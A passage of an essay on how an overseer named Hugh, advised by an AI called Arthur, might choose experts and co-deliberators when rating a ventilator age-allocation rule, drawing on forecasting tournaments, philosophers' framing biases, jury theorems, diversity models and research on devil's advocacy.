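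The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no relation between the two. So although the physician's record on survival gives Hugh good reason to believe her about survival, it gives him hardly any reason to believe her if she predicts that the age rule will damage the public's confidence in hospitals for a generation.

The two groups seem to have moved closer together more because of events than because of argument. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. The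 survey's question differed from the tournament's, so the comparison is loose. Still, if Hugh's physician and statistician disagree about the survival forecasts, he would probably learn more by having someone test the forecasts on last year's patients than from another hour of debate.

### Which experts

Somebody first has to decide who counts as an expert. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concept is "very amorphous". The tournament's organizers wrote to people at academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which were experts. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on forecasts.

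The experts also had more ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a serious danger. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect the experts' knowledge, their social ties, or both.

Hugh faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If he asks the physician to recommend a colleague, she will probably name someone who trained where she did and reads the same journals, so their opinions may not be independent. A statistician who builds survival forecasts may rate them more highly than one whose job is to find their faults.

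People with a financial interest, such as the company that sells the forecasting software, can be well informed, so it seems better for the overseer to hear them and discount what they say a little than to exclude them. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. An overseer who ignored those leaders because they had products to sell would have missed some of the best forecasts available.

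Karger advises people who use the tournament's numbers to try a decision with each group's estimate in turn. If Hugh would rate the age rule above 0.55 on both the physician's figures and the statistician's, Arthur adopts it in either case and Hugh needn't decide whom to believe. Suppose instead that Hugh would rate it 0.62 on the physician's figures and 0.50 on the statistician's. If Arthur thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected rating is 0.56 and the rule narrowly beats the lottery. If he gives the statistician a 60 percent chance of being right, the expected rating is 0.548 and the lottery wins, so in a case this close the choice of experts nearly determines the decision.

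### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

If training in ethics makes people better judges of moral questions, it should at least make their judgments steadier. Hugh has little reason to adopt an ethicist's verdict on a case if it depends on the wording or on which other case she heard first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the version called Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar to stop it, or Drop, in which someone pulls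 a lever that drops a person into its path.

The order made a large difference. The share of people who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first. The average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when people saw it first to 4.2 when they saw it second. On Hugh's scale that is a shift of about 0.17, more than three times the gap between the age rule and the lottery. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

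Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. For this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79 percent chose it when the same options were described in terms of deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 percent.

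The researchers told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long but were just as easily swayed. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a stable opinion, did no better. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two trolley cases alike when they saw them in one order, and 56 percent did in the other. That shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

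The same influences could affect answers to Hugh's question. One can describe the age rule as giving the ventilator to the younger patient or as refusing it to the older one. An ethicist who first considers patients aged 20 and 80 may also reach a different view from one who starts with the 71-year-old and the 72-year-old.

### Replies to the experiments

Some critics doubt that these shifts are errors. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that a person who judges Switch differently after thinking about Push may have learned something from it. This is plausible for a beginner, but less so for a philosopher who has taught both cases for years. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make it reasonable for the wording to affect their choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have affected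 the second scenario each person read as much as the first, but its effect on the second was weaker.

The philosopher Regina Rini argues that when somebody asks Peter Singer about the drowning child, a case he has discussed for more than forty years, he remembers his answer rather than working it out again. Philosophers whose answers shift may therefore be people who never settled on an answer to the trolley problem and don't rely on one in their work. The question about stable opinions was meant to identify such people, but Rini replies that professionals may call their opinions stable because it sounds bad to say otherwise.

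These are averages, so some individuals may not be affected. The order effect could have appeared even if only about a fifth of people were susceptible to it, and Hugh's ethicist might not be one of them. The wording effect leaves room for fewer exceptions, because a difference between 32 and 79 percent means that close to half of the philosophers, at least, would have chosen differently if they had read the other description.

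A later experiment was slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann fixed their analysis in advance and tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. By their stricter standard, the wording of the disease gamble swayed both groups, and it was the only framing that swayed the philosophers. Laypeople were also more willing to divert a shark when the question mentioned the five swimmers this would save and not the fisherman it would kill. Horvath and Wiegmann accept that this shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Over all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their defense of philosophers' expertise is more cautious than chess players or mathematicians would need. They think that philosophers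 may turn out to resist particular distortions, but that nobody can tell which ones without testing.

### Steady verdicts and good arguments

People in these experiments typically gave their verdicts within a minute or two, while Hugh has a whole evening. He doesn't need a verdict from the ethicist, since the rating is his to give, but he can use her knowledge of the arguments. If she points out that his concern for life's stages hardly separates a 71-year-old from a 72-year-old, he can see that she is right without trusting her judgment.

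Philosophers may well be good at this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research which found that philosophers did unusually well on short math problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers.

But a person who is good at finding arguments can find them for a view she holds by accident. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, from 2012, 62 percent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first later endorsed a general principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Only 46 percent of those who had seen Push first endorsed it. The philosophers seem to have chosen the principle to fit their verdicts on the cases, which the order had influenced. The later experiment did not reproduce this result, but philosophers' answers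 about a different principle, on harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had read Push or Drop. Other academics' answers showed no detectable change. The evidence is mixed, but it is reason to be wary of an ethicist who has an elegant principle ready for every case.

Hugh could ask her for the best arguments on each side, and have her go through the cases in more than one order. He should also hear the rule described both ways. In the disaster scenarios, people who had just answered a question with the opposite wording split more evenly on the next one, so hearing both descriptions probably weakens the effect of each. Hugh is as susceptible to order and wording as the philosophers, and Arthur could check this by predicting Hugh's rating under each order and wording. If the predictions ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, Hugh would not yet have a settled judgment for Arthur to follow.

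### Reasons and rank

Experts can also influence people through their status. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the tournament's experts said they were basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the discussion would stall. In other exchanges, people changed their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. Hugh probably defers to experts more than a superforecaster does, particularly to a physician who treats these patients every day. The organizers of the Canadian panel worried about this kind of influence when they excluded health workers.

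Deferring to experts on facts does little damage to fidelity. If competent statisticians broadly agree about the survival forecasts, Hugh will give much the same rating whichever one he believes. But ethicists disagree about age, so if he defers to the ethicist in the room, his rating will depend on which one was available.

Arthur could measure the effect by predicting two versions of the conversation. In one, the ethicist gives her argument against the rule and Hugh knows who she is. In the other, he reads the same argument without a name. If Hugh's rating falls from 0.60 to 0.48 in the first version and to 0.56 in the second, her reasons account for 0.04 of the fall and her position for the other 0.08. With the lottery at 0.55, her reasons alone would not change Arthur's action, but adding her position does. A similar gap would be less troubling if a statistician were making a claim about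 survival rates, because her name is some evidence that her figures are right.

There are reasons to defer even on moral questions. Hugh may reasonably suspect that the ethicist has considered objections he will never have time to reach. An overseer can sincerely want to be guided by wiser people, but he would need some way to recognize them. The experiments on philosophers suggest that a doctorate, a specialty in ethics and a confident opinion are poor signs of steady judgment. Patients also have less reason to accept an ethicist's word about the worth of their remaining years than a statistician's word about their chances.

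### Witnesses and members

The usual remedy, which the organizers in Canada and Dallas both used, is to let experts be witnesses but not members. Hugh could question the physician, the statistician and the ethicist, then weigh what they said after they leave. Their rank would have less time to influence him, and he could limit each of them to the subject she knows. His trust in the physician's survival figures would then be less likely to extend to her views about age.

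For some factual questions, the witness no longer has to be human. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI agents probably now match skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin. Arthur might therefore predict survival as well as the statistician can. But Arthur also proposed the rule, so Hugh would still want somebody else to check Arthur's figures.

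The remedy works well as long as the experts can hand over the facts and leave the values to Hugh, but the phrase "equal prospects" mixes the two. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old each have a 60 percent chance of leaving the hospital alive. Measured by survival, their prospects are equal, and the age rule decides between them. But if they survive, the younger patient can expect another 50 years and the older one another 12. Measured in expected years of life, their prospects are 30 and 7.2, so the younger patient gets the ventilator without anyone applying the age rule. The choice of measure therefore settles much of the moral question that Hugh believes he is about to consider, though the physician who briefs him may regard that choice as technical.

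The number of bands raises the same difficulty. The statistician can say how finely the forecasts separate patients, but she can't determine from her data whether a patient with a 64 percent chance should always come before one with a 61 percent chance. If Hugh doesn't know that someone had to choose the measure and the bands, he won't think to ask about them, and a witness mostly answers what she is asked. A member would still be there an hour later and could interrupt him when he started to reason as though "equal prospects" had only one meaning.

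Hugh could recover some of this by calling the witnesses back. After he writes down his reasons, the physician and the statistician could read them, correct factual mistakes, and mark each place where a technical term conceals a choice, without saying what they would choose. The ethicist could stay for the whole discussion if she kept her own rating to herself, as the moderators in Dallas kept their opinions to themselves. These measures would be imperfect, because an expert who cares about the outcome will notice some mistakes more readily than others. Hugh could pair such an expert with one who leans the other way, so that they would be less likely to overlook the same mistakes.

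## Whether a varied group judges better than an able one

Three intensive-care physicians would know more about survival than a dozen residents, but they have probably read the same journals and may all make the same mistake. Hugh might do better with people who each know less but make different mistakes. Several mathematical models describe this trade-off between ability and variety. The groups in these models vote or search for a solution together, but Hugh decides alone, so the models apply to his choice of co-deliberators only if he treats their opinions as evidence or relies on them for options he would not have thought of.

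### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest of these models in 1785. In it, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The members' errors are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100 percent as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties).

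If three judges are each independently right 80 percent of the time, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time and exactly two are right another 38.4 percent, so their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With eleven independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 75.3 percent of the time. The eleven gain more from voting than the three do, but it would take about 39 of them to match the three.

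Adding less able people can also make a group worse. Suppose a physician who is right 80 percent of the time votes with two people who are each right 60 percent of the time. Their majority is right only 74.4 percent of the time, because the other two sometimes outvote her when she is right. If the other two are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 82.6 percent of the time, so she is better off with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the most accurate rule for independent voters gives each of them a weight that increases with their reliability. Hugh can do this informally, since he doesn't have to count everyone equally, but he has to know who is reliable.

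### What shared errors do

The theorem depends heavily on members judging independently. A standard way to model dependence is to make one member an opinion leader whom each of the others sometimes copies. If the leader is no more reliable than anyone else, copying doesn't change how often each individual is right, but it makes the majority much less reliable.

| How often the others copy the leader | Three judges, each right 80% of the time | Eleven judges, each right 60% of the time |
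|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.6% | 75.3% |
| One time in five | 86.1% | 69.3% |
| Half the time | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| Always | 80% | 60% |

If the other members of a group copy its leader half the time, eleven people judge hardly better than one. A more varied group can then judge better than an abler one. If three people judge independently and are each right 75 percent of the time, their majority is right 84.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for three abler people who copy their leader half the time. In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) also uses an opinion leader to work out when a more varied group of voters beats a more competent one.

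Hugh could prevent copying by asking everyone for a written opinion before anybody speaks, but that wouldn't make their errors independent. People who have read the same misleading briefing can make the same mistake in separate rooms. Suppose the briefing is sound three times in four, and each reader is right 70 percent of the time when it is sound and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading. Each reader is then right 60 percent of the time overall, but however many of them vote, their majority will never be right more than 75 percent of the time. A majority of eleven independent judges with the same individual accuracy would do slightly better. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem that allows for such shared influences, in which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible.

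Discussion makes people's opinions less independent, because they end up relying on the same evidence. It also tends to make each person's opinion more reliable, because each has more evidence to use, and a varied group has more to share. This trade-off is good for Hugh because he keeps whatever evidence the others brought, and the loss of independence matters little to him since he isn't counting votes.

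### Hong and Page's relay

The best-known argument for variety concerns the search for a good solution among thousands, not a vote between two answers. Hong and Page (2004) reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a random team beat a team of the best individual performers in a computer simulation. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) later reproduced the simulation with slightly different settings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*.

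Grim and colleagues arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a loop, which they call a landscape, and gave each a random value from 1 to 100, where higher is better. Each agent is a simple program whose search rule is three different numbers from 1 to 12. An agent with the rule (4, 12, 5) checks the solution four places ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same from its current position with twelve, then five, and returns to four. It stops when none of its numbers leads to a higher value. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the relay continues until no agent can find a higher value. The group's score is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

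Of the 1,320 possible rules, the researchers compared the nine that scored best individually with nine drawn at random. Over 1,000 landscapes, the random nine averaged 94.82 and the best nine 92.53, and the random nine scored higher 97.6 percent of the time.

The best agents lose because they are too similar. On one landscape, the nine best rules used only five different numbers, and every rule included both 4 and 12. Nine random rules use about eleven of the twelve numbers on average. When one of the best agents gets stuck, its teammates mostly try the same steps and get stuck too.

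*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. To adapt it to Hugh's hospital, suppose the staff want the fastest way to get a ventilator from storage to a ward. They have four procedures, a to d, of which d is the best. The table shows which procedure each of three people would recommend after starting from each of the four.

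| Starting procedure | Value | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Ana is the best of the three. The procedures she ends with have an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.69 each for Ben and Cleo. But if three people who think exactly like Ana start from a, they move to b and stay there, because they all get stuck at b. If Ben joins her, he gets them from b to c, and she gets them from c to d. Ben and Cleo together average 0.81 without Ana, while a group of people who think exactly like Ana averages 0.75, however large it is.

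### How little the theorem proves

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain their simulation. The example meets its main conditions:

- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the group is at any other solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- Extra copies of a solver add nothing, and the supply of copies is unlimited.

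If these conditions hold and no two solutions have the same value, then at some group size a random group beats an equal number of the best solvers from a larger random draw. In a 2007 book, Page called the claim that diversity trumps ability as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick a random group of fifty, which will almost certainly include all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so the best fifty of those picks will all be copies of her. The theorem's conditions guarantee that all six solvers together find the best solution, so the random group always succeeds, while the fifty copies sometimes fail because she sometimes fails alone. This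 result doesn't help an employer choose fifty different people from a pile of applications. Thompson points out that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do.

Romaniega makes a similar case by listing ten assumptions behind the theorem and showing that it can fail without some of the technical ones. He also proves that ability beats diversity under different assumptions, which he considers more realistic and which don't involve copies. He thinks a group needs somebody who can make progress where the others are stuck. The example supports him. Ben and Cleo both make different recommendations from Ana, but only Ben adds anything, because he can improve on b.

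Thompson also criticized the simulation. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group, so she attributed Hong and Page's result to randomness. Grim and colleagues have a good answer. Hong and Page's measure compares rules position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues chose groups to cover as many different numbers as possible, these groups clearly beat the random ones. So a wider range of approaches does help in the simulation, even though the theorem adds almost nothing.

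These criticisms matter for Landemore, whose case for lotteries uses Hong and Page's result to argue that large, varied assemblies should make better decisions than a few of the wisest people. Romaniega objects that the theorem needs many more conditions than Landemore mentions and that real politics doesn't meet them. For example, the theorem implies that the random group will always reach the correct answer unanimously. Landemore's defenders can reply that she needs only the weaker claim that variety sometimes outweighs ability, which Grim and colleagues agree still holds. But that doesn't mean variety outweighs ability in legislatures, or in Hugh's meeting.

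### Rough and smooth landscapes

In the original simulation, a solution's value is unrelated to the values of its neighbors. Most real problems are probably more orderly. If sorting patients into five bands works well, for example, sorting them into six is unlikely to work very badly. Grim and colleagues made their landscapes smoother by assigning random values to only some of the points and joining these with straight slopes. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, the nine best agents beat the nine random ones by a small but consistent margin. With the points six places apart, the best agents scored 76.0 and the random ones 75.6.

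Smoothness also affects whether the best agents are experts. An early version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, reports a correlation of only 0.16 between agents' scores on different landscapes of the original rough kind, so the "best" agents were mostly lucky. The correlation rose to 0.96 on smoother landscapes, where the random points were two places apart. A physician whose forecasts are accurate year after year is more like the best agents on a smooth landscape, so the original result gives Hugh little reason to replace her with a random resident.

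Other changes favor variety again. On a landscape where the best agents had been winning, the random ones overtook them when the rules could use numbers up to 24 instead of 12. Random agents also did better when everyone searched at once from the best point anybody had found, instead of taking turns. Larger groups favored them too, which weakens the case for variety for Hugh, since he will talk to only a few people. When everyone searched at once, mixed groups beat both the purely expert and the purely random ones, and groups with three or four experts out of nine were among the best.

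Copying that proportion would be a mistake, because nobody knows how rough Hugh's problem is or how many approaches to it exist. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also replicated Hong and Page's models and concludes that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. But mixed groups do well for a plausible reason. One expert contributes most of what several similar experts would, so the next place is often better given to someone who would try a different approach.

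### Small groups and yes-or-no questions

A search among thousands of solutions is a poor model of many questions Hugh will face, such as whether the hospital's survival forecasts are accurate enough to support more than three bands. *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf, 2026) models small groups that discuss a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct.

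In this model, each person consults five sources of evidence and adopts the answer that most of them support. There are 13 or 17 sources in all, and some are more reliable than others. The experts are the nine people whose sources make them right most often, and they mostly rely on the same few excellent sources. Duijf compared them with teams of nine whose members shared as few sources as possible. The teams either voted on their opinions, pooled their evidence and counted each piece once, or pooled it and counted a piece again each time somebody repeated it.

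The varied teams won when the sources were right 70 or 75 percent of the time on average, and the experts won when the average was 55 or 60 percent. At 65 percent the experts usually won narrowly, but with 17 sources the varied teams won if they pooled their evidence. Apart from that case, the same side won whichever of the three methods the teams used.

When the teams voted on their opinions, two experts disagreed at most 25 percent of the time, so the expert team was never more than 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. It still beat the varied team if its members were individually more accurate by over 8 points, and lost if the gap was smaller. When the teams pooled their evidence, the experts had the nine best sources, while the varied team had all 13 or 17. The extra sources helped only if they were good enough, just as the physician did better with colleagues who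 were right 70 percent of the time but worse with colleagues who were right 60 percent of the time.

Contrary to Landemore, Duijf concludes that if accuracy were all that mattered, organizers of small citizens' assemblies should prefer expertise to variety. Research on voters suggests that they are right less than 80 percent of the time, and probably less than 70 percent, which is the range where experts do better. However, this estimate is rough, and it describes people before they have had any help. A good briefing gives everyone more reliable sources, and could move a panel into the range where varied groups do better. On the survival forecasts, a dozen residents would probably do worse than three statisticians if they had only their relatives' hospital stays to go on, but they might not after a day with the hospital's records and someone to explain them.

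### When the members want different things

All these models assume that there is a right answer. Hong and Page also assume that everyone recognizes an improvement as soon as somebody finds it. Real groups often don't, and some of Shao's agreed on a wrong answer. The relay also requires every agent to rank the solutions in the same order. That is reasonable when the agents are choosing how to move ventilators, because everyone wants the fastest way, but not when they are choosing how to allocate them.

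Suppose someone proposes a third option, which is to use the age rule if the patients are at least ten years apart and hold a lottery otherwise. Hugh and the geriatrician rate the options as follows.

| Option | Hugh | Geriatrician |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Age rule | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Age rule with a ten-year minimum gap | 0.70 | 0.40 |

If they start from the age rule, both would gladly move to the version with a minimum gap. She would then move to the lottery, he would move back, and the relay would never end. Adding more people with different values would give the group more ways to keep returning to the same options.

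Some of the benefit remains, because both of them prefer the minimum gap to the original rule. Since Hugh alone gives the rating, he can also let the others search, then judge what they find by his own standard. The geriatrician might think of the minimum gap while looking for ways to protect older patients, and Hugh can adopt it without sharing her reasons. But she may not tell him about it if she hopes to persuade him to accept the lottery, whereas an agent in Hong and Page's relay never has a reason to hide a good solution.

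Votes are also harder to interpret when people have different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of Condorcet's theorem in which each person votes for whatever seems best for them. Under suitable conditions, the majority then tends to pick what is best for most voters, but the vote ignores how much each person gains or loses. If a rule gives nine residents a benefit of 1 each and three others a loss of 5 each, the nine will vote for it even though it does more harm than good. Before Hugh takes a majority as evidence, he should ask whether people are voting for what suits them or for what they think is right.

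### When the standard is the overseer's own values

The right answer for Arthur is whatever Hugh's considered judgment supports, so the models may still seem to apply. Even if nobody else shares Hugh's values, some people could judge what those values imply more accurately than others. An old friend might be right 80 percent of the time and a stranger 55 percent. Ability would then mean knowing Hugh well, and his friends would be the experts, with the usual risk that they all misjudge him in the same way.

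This works only if there is a fact about what Hugh's values imply before the discussion begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems don't need moral truths to be independent of people. A standard that a society has constructed for itself would do, provided it was constructed beforehand. But the right answer can't depend on who is in the group or how they deliberate. If Carlsmith is correct that reflection partly creates a person's values, Hugh's right answer may depend on both. His ratings after an evening with the administrators and after an evening with the geriatrician's group could then differ and both be correct, so neither group would be more accurate.

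Hugh could reduce the difficulty by writing down, before he meets anyone, the judgments he is already sure of. One might be that a difference of a few months should never decide who gets a ventilator. The people he meets can't change whether a proposed rule respects that judgment, and a varied group would be good at finding cases in which it doesn't. Under the ten-year minimum, for example, a 70-year-old would go ahead of someone who had just turned 80 but not ahead of someone a month short of 80, so a few weeks could still decide whether the 70-year-old is guaranteed a ventilator or has to enter a lottery.

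## Sincere and assigned opponents

A varied group can suggest options Hugh would have missed, yet everyone in it may be content with the age rule. If he wants someone to argue against the rule, he can invite the geriatrician, whose dissent is sincere because she believes age should never break a tie. Or he can use assigned dissent by asking a colleague to play devil's advocate and argue her side for the evening, whatever the colleague thinks.

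Each has advantages. The geriatrician has probably thought about the question for years, and she is less likely to drop a good objection because the conversation has become awkward. The colleague is easier to find, has nothing to gain from the result and will stop when Hugh tells him to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that people would learn the same from a sincere opponent and an assigned one, even if both made exactly the same points, and tested this.

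### The same words from two kinds of opponent

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her first experiment. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and every participant initially favored an award below $150,000.

The experimenters wrote all the messages that each participant received from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third agreed too, argued for a high award as a sincere opinion, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in the last two cases.

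Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere opponent had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts that supported their original position. So the colleague could make all the geriatrician's points and still leave Hugh more attached to the age rule than the geriatrician would.

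Perhaps people discounted the devil's advocate because they couldn't tell what the advocate believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed scripted objections. In some groups the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her assigned argument, or knew that she agreed with it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, which all had about the same effect.

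Surprisingly, a devil's advocate who believed every word, and whom the group knew to believe it, still did worse than a dissenter whom nobody had asked to play a part. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains this by arguing that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. If Hugh answers the colleague's objection, the colleague has no opinion to give up, so Hugh can't tell whether the answer was any good. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. They do suggest that Hugh should ask the geriatrician what she thinks of the rule, because he may lose much of the benefit of her sincerity if he asks her to "play devil's advocate".

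Both experiments measured the thoughts people had, so neither could show that people made better decisions. A balanced list of thoughts is a good sign, but Hugh could consider both sides at length and still get the answer wrong.

### Disagreement and the search for evidence

The people around Hugh may also influence what he chooses to read before he gives his rating. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Lüthgens found that groups, like individuals, prefer information that supports the option they already favor. The more members had chosen the same option beforehand, the stronger this preference was, partly because groups that agreed were more confident and more committed to their choice. The researchers found the same pattern among managers.

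For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. In some groups everyone favored the same option, and in others the members were split two to one. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information, and confidence again explained much of the effect. On this evidence, a colleague who pretends to object after three administrators have agreed with Hugh would probably not make him doubtful enough to look for evidence against the rule. Hugh could let the geriatrician choose half of what he reads, whoever deliberates with him.

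### Choosing a pilot

A fair search for information is useful only if it leads to better decisions. To measure that, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, A to D. There were ten facts about each candidate, all clearly favorable or unfavorable and of similar importance, and together they made C the correct choice. But in most groups, each member saw only six of the ten facts about each candidate.

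| Candidate | All ten facts | The six facts each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 favorable, 3 unfavorable | 3 favorable, 3 unfavorable |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 favorable, 6 unfavorable | 4 favorable, 2 unfavorable |

The researchers produced this misleading picture by choosing which facts the members had in common. All three members knew A's four good points, but each knew a different two of its six bad points. All three also knew C's three bad points and one of its good points, but each knew a different two of its other six good points. Nobody could tell from their own facts that C was best, but the group could work it out by combining their facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

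The students studied their facts for 25 minutes, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything back. The researchers used these preferences to form the groups. They told the students that each of them knew some things the others didn't and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision, with no time limit. For comparison, some groups received all the facts from the start.

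| Members' situation before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one of them preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

In 46 groups, the members disagreed at the start and all of them were wrong. These groups still found the right answer more than three times as often as the groups that agreed. It made no difference whether the members were split two to one or each preferred a different candidate.

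Video recordings suggest that disagreement helped by prompting more discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent. Members of one group that agreed compared preferences, saw that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. People in the groups that disagreed had to defend their favorites, so more facts came out about all the candidates, including C. Their discussions were also a little less biased toward facts that everybody knew, but the amount of discussion seems to have mattered more than its balance.

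This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between 7 and 26 percent was only just statistically significant. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's 1985 study, which introduced this kind of problem, groups meant to disagree did no better than the others, with 12 percent choosing correctly compared with 24 percent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier researchers didn't reliably create disagreement, because they only handed out different facts and hoped that different preferences would follow. The 62 percent figure also needs caution, because researchers can't randomly choose who will see through misleading facts. The members who preferred C from the start may have differed from the others in ways that also helped their groups.

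Hugh decides alone, so what individuals learned is more relevant to him than what the groups chose. When the students later wrote down everything they remembered, the three members of a group that had disagreed had learned 9.5 facts from one another in total, compared with 5.2 in groups that had agreed. They could have learned up to 48, because 24 facts were each known to only one member and new to the other two. Even the groups that had disagreed therefore missed or forgot four-fifths of what they could have taught one another. The groups that had all the facts from the start always chose correctly. So before relying on an argument to bring out the facts, Hugh should ask everyone to write down what they know and have Arthur combine it into one list.

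A list will leave things out, because people often don't realize that something they know is relevant until somebody disputes their view. The geriatrician may not think to mention how often hospitals record a patient's age wrongly until Hugh calls age an objective test. As with the pilots, she can also help him without being right. Even if he rejects her view that age should never matter, their argument could lead him to a rule that neither of them proposed.

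### In defense of devil's advocates

Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Hugh may have no sincere dissenter available, and would then need to know whether a devil's advocate is better than nobody. The evidence on that question is more encouraging. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* that past research found groups perform better with a devil's advocate than when they rely on expert advice without any conflict. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent also has to propose an alternative. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that both techniques improve decisions, but point out that the benefit may come from the structure they give the discussion rather than from dissent.

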